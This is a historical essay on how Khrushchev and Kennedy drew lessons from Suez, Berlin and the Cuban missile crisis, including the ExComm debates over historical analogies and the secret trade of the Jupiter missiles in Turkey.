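A comparison with France suggests that the Soviet notes mattered less. Mollet understood the threat, since his reply complained about references to long-range weapons. France was less exposed to American financial pressure that week, and its government wanted to keep fighting. It stopped because it could not continue without the British. If fear of a Soviet attack had decided the matter, the French should have been about as eager to stop as the British.

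The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* concludes that the threat had no impact, which may be slightly too strong. Eden told Bulganin that the moment was grave, and after the ceasefire he stressed the Russian danger in a telephone call with Eisenhower. But by then he badly needed American sympathy, and emphasizing the Soviet threat was a good way to ask for it. The notes probably made the ministers more anxious without changing their decisions.

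### How the outcome looked from Moscow

Khrushchev saw Britain and France ignore the United Nations for several days, receive his notes, and stop fighting about a day later. He could not see the British cabinet's discussions or the Treasury's accounts. The CIA at first drew much the same conclusion as he did. Its *Current Intelligence Bulletin* (1956) for 7 November described the quick acceptance of a ceasefire as "a sharp turn toward caution" after the notes arrived.

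In his memoirs, *Khrushchev Remembers* (1970), Khrushchev wrote that the fighting had stopped 22 hours after the Soviet government delivered its note. He knew that Eisenhower had opposed the invasion but dismissed this as a gesture to public opinion. Retired leaders have reason to exaggerate their successes, so a remark from June 1957 is better evidence. Anastas Mikoyan, a senior member of the Presidium, told a closed meeting of the party's Central Committee that everyone acknowledged that the missile warning had decided Egypt's fate. Mikoyan also had reason to exaggerate, because he was defending Khrushchev against rivals who had just tried to remove him, but the argument would have been little use if his listeners had found it absurd.

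The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali worked from Presidium records that the Russian government declassified in 2003. *Nikita Khrushchev's Hard Bargains*, the New York Sun's review of their book, reports that Khrushchev never understood why Britain and France had halted and was convinced that his bluff had worked. Sergey Radchenko, who has also worked in the Russian archives, says the same in the ChinaTalk interview *Inside the Soviet Cold War Machine*. Vladislav Zubok and Hope Harrison take a similar view in an essay on Khrushchev's "nuclear education", as does William Taubman in his biography of Khrushchev. These scholars share many sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

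Khrushchev used talk of missiles to intimidate people before Suez. Maloney recounts that on a visit to London in April 1956, Khrushchev told Eden and other ministers that the Soviet Union had rockets of various ranges, with no apparent effect on British policy. *Back from the Brink*, Weil's (2011) undergraduate thesis on Khrushchev's foreign policy, describes a Leninist principle that Soviet leaders should keep pressing an opponent even from a weak position. The events of November probably made Khrushchev more confident that such threats worked. By Levy's definition, that counts as learning, even though the belief was false.

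He may also have overlooked evidence to the contrary. Maloney argues that the confrontation continued for weeks after the ceasefire. The Soviet Union tested a large thermonuclear weapon on 17 November and sent more than 20 bombers over the Arctic two or three days later. The United States replied with a much larger exercise by 72 B-47 bombers, some of which carried nuclear weapons without their cores. Soviet activity then returned to normal. On this account, Khrushchev had seen within a month that the Americans could outdo him. But Maloney also infers the effect of the American flights from their timing, and he acknowledges that Khrushchev's memoirs do not mention them.

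Blum writes that the British and French governments both realised they could no longer act effectively without American support. Britain responded by moving closer to the United States and relying more on its nuclear protection, while France under Charles de Gaulle built its own nuclear force. The different responses make sense, because the British had felt the financial pressure most directly and the French had watched their ally give in to it. Eden kept his original analogy after he resigned in January 1957. He described the theme of his memoirs, *Full Circle* (1960), as the lessons of the 1930s and their application to the 1950s.

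### Berlin, 1958 to 1961

Khrushchev soon had better weapons to boast about. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested a missile that could reach the United States, and in October it used one to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November 1959 he told journalists that a single factory had produced 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year. In fact, the Soviet Union had only a handful of launchers for intercontinental missiles.

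Khrushchev used the threat of war most persistently over Berlin. The western half of the city lay deep inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops had been there since 1945. In November 1958 he gave the three governments six months to agree to leave, after which he would give East Germany control of their access routes to the city. This was brinkmanship, deliberately raising the risk of war to make an opponent give way. He expected the three governments to accept new terms rather than fight over the roads to Berlin.

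The Western powers refused to leave West Berlin. Mikoyan led opposition to the policy inside the Presidium, and Khrushchev let the deadline pass. But Western foreign ministers had agreed to discuss Berlin at a conference in Geneva, and Eisenhower invited Khrushchev to visit the United States that September. A leader who already believed that threats worked could easily count this as a partial success.

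Khrushchev tried again when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. He said he would sign a peace treaty with East Germany and that the Soviet Union would respond with force if the Americans then tried to use their access routes. He set a deadline of 31 December. Naftali told HistoryNet that Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak. In September, Khrushchev told the West German ambassador that 90 per cent of Americans would carry Kennedy in their arms if he accepted the Soviet terms.

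Kennedy, who had intelligence that the Soviet Union had the weaker nuclear force, asked Congress for a large increase in the defence budget and called up reserves. In August East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, which stopped its citizens from leaving through West Berlin but left the Western troops and their routes in place. Khrushchev extended his deadline in October and insisted that he had issued the ultimatum to get the Wall, a change of goal that let him treat a failed threat as a success.

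Pressure from East Germany explains much of this policy without reference to Suez. East Germans were leaving through Berlin, and their leader, Walter Ulbricht, urged Khrushchev to act. That accounts for Khrushchev's interest in Berlin and for the Wall, but not for his belief that a deadline would make the Western powers leave. Temperament is another explanation. Weil cites Taubman's view that Khrushchev was hypomanic, meaning unusually energetic and impulsive, and looked for dramatic but simple solutions. This helps explain why he gambled so often. It explains less well why he used threats in 1958 and 1961 but agreed to a partial nuclear test ban in 1963, since his temperament presumably had not changed.

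Khrushchev did not want a nuclear war, and a memory from 1941 worked against the confidence he had gained at Suez. That year, a Soviet commander who had lost his tanks to the Germans shot himself in front of Khrushchev. Khrushchev told this story when he discussed his decisions on Berlin. Radchenko thinks it reminded him that people under strain do not always behave rationally, so a nuclear war might start even if it made no sense for anyone.

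In October 1961 the US deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described how far ahead the American nuclear force was. This made Khrushchev's boasts about missiles hard to sustain, but on 8 January 1962 he still told the Presidium to increase the pressure, without pouring in the last drop that would make the cup overflow. He compared the policy to a meniscus, the curved surface that lets liquid stand slightly above the rim of a full glass. The New York Sun dates this speech to 1961, apparently by mistake.

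### Why he sent missiles to Cuba

In May 1962, Khrushchev decided to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. He planned to have 40 ready to fire, twice the number that could then reach the United States from Soviet territory, and to keep them secret until November. According to Naftali, he intended to appear at the United Nations that month and offer Kennedy a choice between war and an agreement on Berlin, Laos and nuclear testing. "Of course, he will not want war," Khrushchev said. "He will concede." An American U-2 aircraft photographed the missiles in October, before they were all ready, and Khrushchev withdrew them.

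Historians disagree about what he most wanted from the missiles:

- **To defend Cuba.** After the Bay of Pigs, Khrushchev had good reason to expect another American attempt to overthrow Fidel Castro. Radchenko finds at least two occasions in the Russian records when he said that he only wanted to save Cuba from invasion.
- **To correct the nuclear imbalance.** Naftali says that the Soviet Union had about a tenth as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, and that they were slow to prepare and hard to maintain. Shorter-range missiles in Cuba would partly make up for this.
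- **To answer China.** Chinese leaders accused the Soviet Union of betraying revolution and were courting the Cubans. Radchenko argues that Khrushchev could not afford to lose Cuba under those conditions.
- **To gain equal status.** The United States had Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and Khrushchev wanted to give the Americans "a little of their own medicine".

Radchenko rejects the argument that Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba to correct the nuclear imbalance, because he has not found a single passage in the Soviet records where Khrushchev gave that reason. But the records of Presidium meetings are brief notes, and Khrushchev said in his memoirs that the missiles would have evened up the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba. The notes of the Presidium's meeting on 21 May 1962 also make it hard to choose a single motive, because the deployment appears in them both as a way to help Cuba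 hold out and as an "offensive policy".

The aim of defending Cuba does not fully explain why Khrushchev sent missiles. He could have sent conventional troops and announced a treaty, so that an American invasion would have meant killing Soviet soldiers. The missiles make more sense if he also wanted to use them in a negotiation, as Naftali believes. But Naftali relies partly on what Khrushchev told foreign visitors, whom he often tried to frighten or impress.

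Some features of the plan do not fit the Suez precedent. In 1956 Khrushchev made a public threat with missiles that could not reach their targets. In 1962 he secretly shipped real missiles across the Atlantic, which would have been unnecessary if he still thought a bluff was enough. He had probably learned from Berlin and the American disclosures of 1961 that he needed more force behind his threats, but he had not learned from them to expect resistance.

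The most plausible connection between Suez and Cuba is Khrushchev's expectation that Kennedy would accept the missiles rather than go to war over them. His plan depended on this whether he wanted to protect Castro, impress the Chinese or win concessions on Berlin. Suez gave him one reason to expect it, and his low opinion of Kennedy gave him another. He had also put up with American missiles in Turkey and thought the Americans could live with Soviet ones in Cuba. Neither Radchenko nor the review of Fursenko and Naftali quotes him as citing Suez when he chose to send the missiles, so the connection is an inference from how he had behaved since 1956.

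## October 1962: The precedents argued over in the Cuban missile crisis

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building missile bases in Cuba. He and his advisers spent the next six days deciding in secret how to respond. Very few of those present knew that Kennedy was taping many of the meetings. From the recordings, historians can hear which past events the advisers mentioned and at what point in the argument.

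### The thirteen days

The advisers became known as ExComm, short for the Executive Committee of the National Security Council. Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, was a member, as were the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, and General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The main events were these:

- 16 October: Kennedy sees photographs of the missile sites. Most advisers favour a surprise air strike.
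- 17 to 19 October: The advisers divide between an air strike and a naval blockade of Cuba.
- 20 October: Kennedy chooses the blockade but has the armed forces prepare for a strike.
- 22 October: He announces the discovery and the blockade, which he calls a quarantine, on television.
- 24 October: The blockade takes effect. Most Soviet ships carrying weapons have stopped or turned back.
- 26 October: Khrushchev privately suggests withdrawing the missiles if the United States promises not to invade Cuba.
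- 27 October: He publicly demands that the Americans also remove their Jupiter missiles from Turkey. A Soviet crew in Cuba shoots down an American U-2 and kills its pilot. Kennedy accepts the private offer and secretly adds an assurance about the Jupiters.
- 28 October: Khrushchev announces that he will dismantle the missiles.

### Pearl Harbor and the surprise air strike

On the first day hardly anyone raised a moral objection to bombing without warning. Taylor wanted the full benefit of surprise, and Kennedy feared that a warning would give the Soviets time to arm the missiles. Robert Kennedy, who wanted an invasion, wondered aloud whether the United States could create a pretext and "sink the Maine again or something", a reference to the American warship whose loss at Havana in 1898 helped start a war with Spain.

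*Pearl Harbor in Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) traced the mentions of Pearl Harbor through the recordings and papers. General Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, made the first that evening as a warning about escalation, since the Japanese attack had started a war. The next day his superior, John McCone, used the analogy to make a moral objection, writing in a memorandum that an attack without warning would leave the United States to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". McCone wanted to give the Soviet and Cuban governments 24 hours to start dismantling the missiles, and to bomb if they refused.

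On 18 October Kennedy changed his mind about bombing without warning. George Ball, the under secretary of state, had told him that doing so was "like Pearl Harbor" and was conduct one might expect of the Soviet Union. Kennedy had objected that a warning would let Khrushchev hide the missiles or threaten Berlin. He now said that Khrushchev would grab Berlin anyway, and he sketched a plan to announce the discovery on Friday and bomb on Saturday. When Taylor suggested Sunday, Kennedy replied that "Sunday has historic disadvantages". Robert Kennedy, who had been calling for an invasion two days earlier, said that Ball had "a hell of a good point".

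This only replaced a surprise strike with an announced one. Tierney explains how it nevertheless helped the case for a blockade:

1. A surprise strike could be small and aim only at the missile sites.
2. A warning would let Cuban air defences prepare, so the strike would have to be much larger. Khrushchev could also use the time to hide missiles or issue threats of his own.
3. The larger strike carried a greater risk of Soviet retaliation and offered less assurance of destroying the missiles.
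4. The blockade therefore looked better against an announced strike than it had against a surprise one.

Tierney concludes that the analogy alone was enough to rule out a surprise attack, which is probably too strong. At the same meeting, McNamara said the United States could probably keep track of the missiles after a warning, which removed one of Kennedy's reasons for wanting surprise. Two days later, McNamara estimated that a strike would destroy at most two-thirds of them. Kennedy told members of Congress on 22 October that "you would do the Pearl Harbor attack and you'd only get half", so it is unclear what he would have done if the Air Force could have promised to destroy them all. But the analogy did change an option. Ball and McCone raised it in private before Kennedy had decided, and Kennedy took it up within the same conversation.

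Robert Kennedy's later account is less reliable. In *Thirteen Days*, Kennedy (1969) claimed that while the others were still proposing an air strike, he passed his brother a note saying that he now knew how Tojo, Japan's wartime prime minister, had felt when planning Pearl Harbor. Tierney doubts this because nobody has found the note and because recordings from the start of the crisis show Robert Kennedy arguing for an invasion.

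The comparison with Pearl Harbor was poor. Japan attacked in 1941 to win an empire in Asia, whereas the Americans would have been destroying weapons that the Soviets had brought into Cuba by deception. Kennedy had also backed a surprise landing at the Bay of Pigs without much moral hesitation. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state, told him privately that the analogy was "silly", but nobody challenged it in the ExComm meetings. Neustadt and May later praised ExComm for examining its analogies, and Garzon (2023) writes in *Book Review of Thinking Time* that the group "promptly dismissed" the parallels with Pearl Harbor and Suez. On the recordings, however, the advisers were still using the Pearl Harbor analogy on 22 October.

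Tierney thinks the Pearl Harbor analogy succeeded because the 1941 attack was so vivid to Kennedy and his advisers, and because the proposed strike on Cuba would also have involved aircraft coming in from the sea. Kennedy had made his name in the Pacific war. If Tierney is right, a misapplied analogy helped dissuade the government from an attack that might have led to nuclear war.

### Munich, Suez and 1914

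General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, told Kennedy at a meeting with the Joint Chiefs on 19 October that a blockade would lead to war and was "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich" (transcript in Naftali and Zelikow, 2001, *The Presidential Recordings*). He expected the Soviets to use the delay to get their missiles and aircraft ready, so that the United States would drift into a war on worse terms. The comparison was also personal for Kennedy, because support for appeasement had ruined his father's political career.

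Before they left for the White House, the Chiefs had agreed to recommend a massive surprise strike, so LeMay was using Munich to support a position he already held. When Kennedy predicted Soviet reprisals, LeMay also cited Lebanon, where American marines had landed unopposed in 1958, as proof that the Soviets backed down when the United States stood firm. These arguments did not move Kennedy towards an air strike.

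Munich may have had more influence on the decision to act at all. In his speech of 22 October, Kennedy defended the blockade, which LeMay had likened to appeasement, by saying that the 1930s had taught "a clear lesson" about unchallenged aggression. Tierney suggests that the advisers had absorbed the lesson of Munich so thoroughly that they did not need to mention it. This would help explain why they were determined to remove missiles that, as Kennedy told the Chiefs, added to an existing danger but did not create it. But Kennedy gave a more immediate reason, which was that if he did nothing, he would face Khrushchev over Berlin a few months later in a weaker position. He was also willing to trade away the missiles in Turkey, which a strict believer in the lesson of Munich would have refused to do.

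Kennedy himself compared the crisis that morning to the autumn of 1956, calling Egypt and Hungary "the obvious parallels". He feared that attacking Cuba would give the Soviets an opening to take Berlin, just as the attack on Egypt had helped them crush the Hungarian uprising. Khrushchev remembered those weeks in 1956 as proof that nuclear threats worked.

The parallel between Hungary and Berlin was weak in one important respect, because Hungary was already under Soviet control and had no Western troops to defend it, while Berlin had American, British and French garrisons. Kennedy told the Chiefs that if the Soviets seized Berlin, his only alternative would be to fire nuclear weapons. The analogy probably did not change his mind, but it gave him a way to explain to the generals why Cuba was not separate from Berlin. He had already been worried about Berlin for more than a year, the Soviet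 foreign minister had talked tough about it the night before, and he expected trouble there even if he chose a blockade.

There is less evidence for the influence of 1914. In *Thirteen Days*, Robert Kennedy recalled his brother talking about Tuchman's *The Guns of August* and the miscalculations that had led to war. Tierney places such a conversation towards the end of the crisis, after the president had chosen the blockade. It could still have affected how he managed the last days, including his decision not to retaliate at once for the downed U-2. But on 19 October he had already told the Joint Chiefs, without mentioning 1914, that he wanted to avoid nuclear war "by escalation" and to keep "some degree of control". He may have liked Tuchman's book because it matched his existing caution.

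### Llewellyn Thompson's knowledge of Khrushchev

Llewellyn Thompson, who had recently returned from five years as ambassador in Moscow, argued mainly from his personal knowledge of Khrushchev. Rusk called him "our Russian in the room". Thompson's daughters describe an evening in May 1961 when Khrushchev invited the ambassador and his wife to his box at an American ice show (Thompson and Thompson, 2018). They left for dinner at the interval, argued about Berlin and did not return to the show.

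Before the Vienna summit in June 1961, the American embassy in Bonn wanted Kennedy to corner Khrushchev. Thompson advised Kennedy to leave Khrushchev a way to back down. He applied similar reasoning in ExComm, where he recommended a blockade with a firm demand that the Soviets remove the missiles themselves. McNamara, who wanted to use the blockade to open negotiations, called this "the more dangerous form of the blockade". On 20 October, Kennedy decided to begin with a blockade and be ready to bomb within two or three days, which was close to Thompson's proposal.

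Thompson's best-known contribution came on 27 October, when Khrushchev's public demand about Turkey seemed to have replaced his private offer. That afternoon Kennedy added an offer to discuss the public proposals to the draft reply, according to JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). He told the group that the United States would have to take its weapons out of Turkey. "I don't agree, Mr. President," Thompson said. He thought Khrushchev mainly needed to be able to say that he had saved Cuba from invasion. The letter Kennedy sent accepted the private offer and promised nothing about Turkey. Others also favoured this answer. History News Network recounts that Robert Kennedy later claimed credit for it, while Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, at first credited the president.

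Thompson clearly changed the public terms, but the outcome cannot prove he was right about Khrushchev, because Kennedy gave the secret assurance about the Jupiters the same evening.

First-hand knowledge can also mislead. At his farewell meeting with Thompson that summer, Khrushchev said at least five times that he would sign a German peace treaty and end Western access to Berlin. Soviet troops and missiles were already on their way to Cuba. In October Thompson argued that Berlin was the main reason for the missiles, a claim historians still dispute. He knew how Khrushchev behaved under pressure, but he had no better access to Khrushchev's secret plans than anyone else, and he may have given too much weight to their last conversation.

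### What Kennedy and Khrushchev took from the crisis

Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev on 28 October that events had been approaching a point where they "could have become unmanageable". In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, he drew the general lesson that nuclear powers must avoid confrontations that give an adversary "a choice of either a humiliating retreat or a nuclear war". Thompson had warned him in 1961 that following Bonn's advice might leave only "all-out war or ignominious retreat". The crisis therefore probably reinforced an idea Kennedy had already heard, and gave him a reason to state it publicly.

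The hotline came more directly from experience. Khrushchev's letter of 26 October had taken about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, and on 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link. Arms-control specialists had suggested such a link before the crisis, but the delays gave both leaders a practical reason to want one.

Kennedy did not conclude that he should leave Castro alone. Nine days after the speech, he approved a new programme of sabotage against Cuba, even though fear of an American attack had been one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending the missiles.

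Khrushchev appealed to his own past during the crisis. In his letter of 26 October, he wrote that he had taken part in two wars and knew that a war ends only after it has rolled through cities and villages. Four days later he told Czechoslovak leaders that the world had truly been on the verge of war, and that he had won because Cuba had survived. He could have counted this as another successful threat, by the reasoning he had applied to Suez. In December he proposed to Kennedy that they end nuclear testing. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him that month, later reported that Khrushchev admitted he had been scared and said it would have been insane not to be.

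### Did fear end Khrushchev's nuclear threats?

The political scientist Michael Cohen, in *When Proliferation Causes Peace* (2017), argues that it did. On his account, a leader with new nuclear weapons expects threats to work and keeps making them until a crisis makes nuclear war seem imminent. When he next considers making a threat, he remembers the fear he felt, judges the danger to be greater than he used to, and holds back. Cohen finds a similar change in Pervez Musharraf, Pakistan's leader, after the crisis with India in 2001 and 2002.

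A rival explanation is that Khrushchev learned new facts. Marvin Kalb, then an American reporter in Moscow, writes in the Shorenstein Center's *The Challenges of Nuclear “Miscalculation”* that Khrushchev was "very surprised" by Kennedy's show of strength and learned to calculate more carefully. A leader who now expected resistance would stop making threats whether or not he had been afraid.

Khrushchev's earlier behaviour gives Cohen's argument some support, because the American disclosures of October 1961 had not stopped him from planning more pressure. The nuclear balance was not much different in November 1962, but he set no more deadlines over Berlin. But he was frightened by the crisis and learned something about Kennedy at the same time, so the two explanations are very hard to separate.

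Khrushchev still made some threats after the crisis. In January 1963 Kennedy said that he was not "lulled by the momentary calm of the sea" (quoted in Coleman, *Introduction to The Presidential Recordings of John F. Kennedy, Volume 4*). That spring the Soviet ambassador brought a message from Khrushchev that Robert Kennedy refused to accept because it was so harsh. Thompson and Thompson report that it included a threat to shoot down the U-2s still flying over Cuba, and that the president considered sending an envoy to Moscow to calm things down. Threatening single aircraft was far less serious than issuing an ultimatum over Berlin, but it does not suggest that fear had made Khrushchev cautious about everything.

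Other causes also contributed to the thaw of 1963. In January 1963 Khrushchev said that the Berlin Wall had made a German peace treaty less urgent. But he had still planned to raise the Berlin question in November 1962, more than a year after the Wall went up, so the Wall does not explain why he dropped the matter when he did.

China matters more than fear in explaining the test ban. In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered a treaty to ban tests everywhere except underground, and Khrushchev turned it down. He accepted much the same terms in July 1963, and the three governments signed the treaty on 5 August. If fear alone had changed his mind, he could have accepted the partial ban that winter. Instead he and the Americans argued for months about inspections for a complete ban, while the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, pressed Kennedy to keep trying. In July, Soviet and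 Chinese leaders failed to settle their quarrel at talks in Moscow, so Khrushchev had less reason to avoid an agreement that China would denounce.

Cohen's argument therefore fits the end of the Berlin ultimatums better than it fits the treaty. Even on the ultimatums, the evidence is limited, because Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, and he had only two years to show whether he would make such a threat again.

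## 1962 to 1969: The hidden missile trade and the lessons drawn without it

President Kennedy promised to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey as part of the October 1962 settlement, but only nine American officials knew of the promise. They kept it secret for about 25 years. Meanwhile, politicians, journalists and scholars drew lessons from an account in which Khrushchev had backed down and Kennedy had conceded almost nothing.

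### The evening of 27 October

When ExComm broke up that evening, the president called eight men into the Oval Office. Burr and Nuti list them in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* as Robert Kennedy, McNamara, Roswell Gilpatric, Rusk, Ball, Thompson, Sorensen and McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser.

Rusk proposed the solution. He later said that the Jupiters were coming out anyway, so the Russians might as well be told. Bundy remembered stricter terms: there could be no bargain over Turkey, but the president was determined to remove the missiles once the crisis was over, and any Soviet mention of this assurance would cancel it. The group agreed to tell nobody else.

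Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, at the Justice Department at 7.45. In his cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published, Dobrynin reported that Kennedy spoke of strong pressure on the president to return fire if Cuba shot at more American aircraft, and said the United States would bomb the missile bases if it had to. Kennedy said the Soviet Union would then respond in Europe, and millions would die. He offered to end the blockade and promise not to invade Cuba, and asked for an answer the next day.

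Dobrynin asked, "And what about Turkey?" Robert Kennedy answered that the president saw no insurmountable difficulty. The president would need four to five months and could say nothing in public, because NATO had formally decided to put the missiles there and an American announcement would split the alliance. The American ambassador in Ankara had also warned Washington that day that the United States would lose much if the Turks came to believe it was trading away their interests to appease an enemy.

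Robert Kennedy described the conversation differently in his *Memorandum for Dean Rusk on Meeting with Anatoly F. Dobrynin* (1962). He wrote that he had ruled out any quid pro quo, but was sure that these matters could be resolved once some time had passed, "four or five months". Someone crossed out that sentence by hand. Both records give the same number of months, but they differ on whether there was a deal. Dobrynin's is more credible on this, because Kennedy dated his memorandum 30 October, the day he was trying hardest to leave no trace of an agreement.

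Khrushchev wrote privately to the president on 28 October to confirm the arrangement, and Robert Kennedy handed the letter back on the 30th. According to the *Telegram from Soviet Ambassador to the USA A F Dobrynin* (1962), Kennedy confirmed the understanding but feared that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". He pointed out that the president had kept an earlier oral promise to withdraw some American soldiers from Thailand. In Kennedy's own *Memorandum for The Secretary of State* (1962), Dobrynin protests that his government never meant to publish the letters, and Kennedy replies that Moscow had also said it never meant to put missiles in Cuba.

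Bundy and Rusk continued to insist that this was an assurance and not a trade, since the president already wanted the Jupiters gone. That is hard to accept, because the missiles were still in place in October 1962, and in November State Department officials drafted a case for leaving them there or postponing the matter. Without the promise, the missiles might have stayed for years.

### Who did not know

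Vice President Johnson had taken part in the ExComm discussion of the Jupiters and had suggested how to persuade the Turks to give them up, but nobody told him about the promise. The list of nine also leaves out the CIA director, McCone, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Taylor. McNamara and Rusk testified to Congress that there had been no deal, and Kennedy and McNamara told the Italian prime minister, Amintore Fanfani, the same thing in January 1963. The Soviets kept the secret from their ally Castro. Garthoff (1995) notes in *Russian Foreign Ministry Documents On the Cuban Missile Crisis* that Mikoyan spent part of November with Castro in Havana without mentioning the trade, an idea Castro found repugnant.

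The administration still had to remove the missiles without appearing to keep a bargain. It decided to withdraw the Jupiters in Italy as well, so that the withdrawal from Turkey would attract less attention, and told both governments that Polaris submarines would replace an obsolete weapon. The Turkish military was reluctant, so Washington reversed planned cuts in military aid and offered early delivery of fighter-bombers (Burr and Nuti, 2023, part 2). McNamara put John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, in charge of the removal and told him not to ask why. The Air Force began dismantling the missiles in Turkey on 15 April 1963. Ten days later McNamara told Kennedy that the last one "came down yesterday" (*Note from Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, 1963).

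Some outsiders guessed that there had been a trade. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, visited Rome in January 1963 and found that almost everyone he talked to believed in a Soviet-American agreement. Senator John Stennis was also convinced of one, but neither man had proof.

### "Adlai wanted a Munich"

The president began spreading a false account on 28 October, within hours of Khrushchev's announcement. According to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022), he telephoned the three surviving former presidents. He told Truman that he had rejected the proposal on Turkey and that the Soviets had then accepted the earlier terms.

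In early December the *Saturday Evening Post* published "In Time of Crisis", by Stewart Alsop and Charles Bartlett, two journalists close to the president. They quoted Rusk's remark during the crisis, "We're eyeball to eyeball, and I think the other fellow just blinked." "Adlai wanted a Munich," an unnamed official told them, because Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations, had wanted to trade American bases for Cuban ones.

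Stevenson had indeed urged the president on 17 October to say that missile bases anywhere were negotiable. Three days later he proposed offering to give up the American naval base at Guantánamo, in Cuba, and left open later talks on the missiles in Turkey and Italy. Kornbluh (2022), in *How JFK Sacrificed Adlai Stevenson and the Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that Kennedy secretly adopted this advice. Kennedy did follow it on Turkey, but he never offered Guantánamo. Stevenson also wanted to announce at the start that the United States was willing to negotiate, whereas Kennedy made his offer in secret, at the last moment and together with a threat to bomb. Still, if trading bases amounted to a Munich, that charge applied to Kennedy as much as to Stevenson.

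Kennedy may have written the insult himself. He assured Stevenson that he had not talked to any newspapermen about the crisis. But Bartlett said in an oral history interview that he had shown Kennedy the passage on Stevenson before publication and that Kennedy did not object. Portside's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022) reproduces the Archive's account of letters from 1964 in which Alsop's editor asked about a manuscript page with Kennedy's handwriting on it. Alsop replied that he had returned the manuscript to Kennedy and that it had "long since been reduced to ashes". Alsop's son recalled his father saying that Kennedy had written in the Munich line, but Alsop's memoirs say only that Kennedy left it in. Kennedy therefore almost certainly approved the line and probably wrote it, though his authorship can no longer be proved.

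This is an unusually clear case of a historical analogy used for show. Kennedy made the missile trade, then let his friends use Munich to discredit Adlai Stevenson, who had first suggested it.

### The memoirs and the disclosure

Kennedy's aides continued the story after his death in 1963. Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, both published accounts in 1965 that attributed the outcome to the decision to answer Khrushchev's first message and ignore his second. Schlesinger called this a thought of "breathtaking simplicity and ingenuity" in a passage quoted by History News Network. He was not among the nine and may have believed this explanation, but Sorensen had been in the room.

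The truth came out in pieces:

- **1969:** In *Thirteen Days*, published after his assassination, Robert Kennedy says he refused a quid pro quo but told Dobrynin that the missiles in Turkey would soon be gone.
- **1970:** İsmet İnönü, who had been Turkey's prime minister during the crisis, tells parliament that his government learned in 1963 of an American deal with the Soviet Union.
- **1974:** The second volume of Khrushchev's memoirs states that Kennedy promised to remove the missiles from Turkey and Italy in exchange for the withdrawal from Cuba.
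- **1988:** Bundy describes the Oval Office meeting in *Danger and Survival* and admits that the group "denied in every forum that there was any deal".
- **1989:** At a conference in Moscow, Sorensen confesses that he edited *Thirteen Days*, and that he cut a "very explicit" statement in Robert Kennedy's diary that the Jupiters were part of the deal.
- **1994:** The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein publish Dobrynin's cable in English.

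An attentive reader could have recognized the offer before 1988. The political scientist Graham Allison, whose *Essence of Decision* (1971) became the standard study of the crisis, read *Thirteen Days* and concluded that the offer "could not have been plainer". Kornbluh counts Allison among the scholars whom the early memoirs misled, but they did not mislead him on this point.

The ExComm recordings, released in 1997, revealed a further problem with the memoirs. Sheldon Stern, the Kennedy Library's historian for 23 years, was the first scholar to evaluate the recordings. They show that on 27 October the president pressed for a missile trade while most of his advisers resisted. He complained that they might soon be invading Cuba "all because we wouldn't take missiles out of Turkey". Schwarz (2013), in *The Real Cuban Missile Crisis*, draws on Stern's work to argue that every sentence of a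 typical summary of the crisis is misleading or wrong.

### Did Khrushchev need the promise?

Historians who reject the official story still disagree about whether the Jupiters affected Khrushchev's decision. Lebow and Stein think they did, because the promise gave him something to gain and made the withdrawal less painful. In his private letter of 28 October, Khrushchev wrote that his public terms took account of the president's agreement on Turkey. He had an interest in saying so, since he was trying to hold Kennedy to the agreement. But two days later he also told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that "mutual concession brought us victory", according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @60* (2022).

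The main counterargument is about timing. In their history of the crisis, *"One Hell of a Gamble"* (1997), Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali conclude that on 28 October, before anyone had read out Dobrynin's report, Khrushchev told the Presidium that it would have to retreat. A Soviet crew had shot down the U-2 without his permission, and he expected an American attack. In his memoirs he called the promise "symbolic" because the Jupiters were already obsolete. Mikoyan told the Cubans that Soviet leaders had not thought of trading for the bases in Turkey until the American columnist Walter Lippmann suggested it on 25 October. His remark deserves less weight because his listeners detested the idea.

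Khrushchev had probably decided to withdraw but had not yet sent his answer. Dobrynin's report may have made him quicker to accept and less inclined to haggle, but it contained both a warning and a promise, and no record shows their separate effects.

The official story was incomplete on either view, and the people who told it also neglected a public concession. Fursenko and Naftali's *Using KGB Documents* summarises the public terms as the withdrawal of the missiles in exchange for an American guarantee not to invade Cuba. Anyone who concluded in 1962 that Kennedy had won by firmness alone had to treat that guarantee as worthless, although Khrushchev did not.

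### Three lessons from the official story

The first lesson was that an opponent backs down when the United States stands firm. A Pentagon study called "Some Lessons from Cuba" concluded that an "integrated use of national power" had forced the Soviets to give way. The study was written without knowledge of the promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, so it could describe the pressure on Khrushchev accurately but could not judge whether pressure alone had been enough.

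Officials also concluded that they could apply force in small, controlled steps. Kennedy had begun with a blockade, held the air strike in reserve and given Khrushchev time to think at each stage. This lesson has a better basis than the first, because Kennedy did take those steps in that order. But his last step combined a threat with an offer, and a planner who knew only about the threat would copy only that part.

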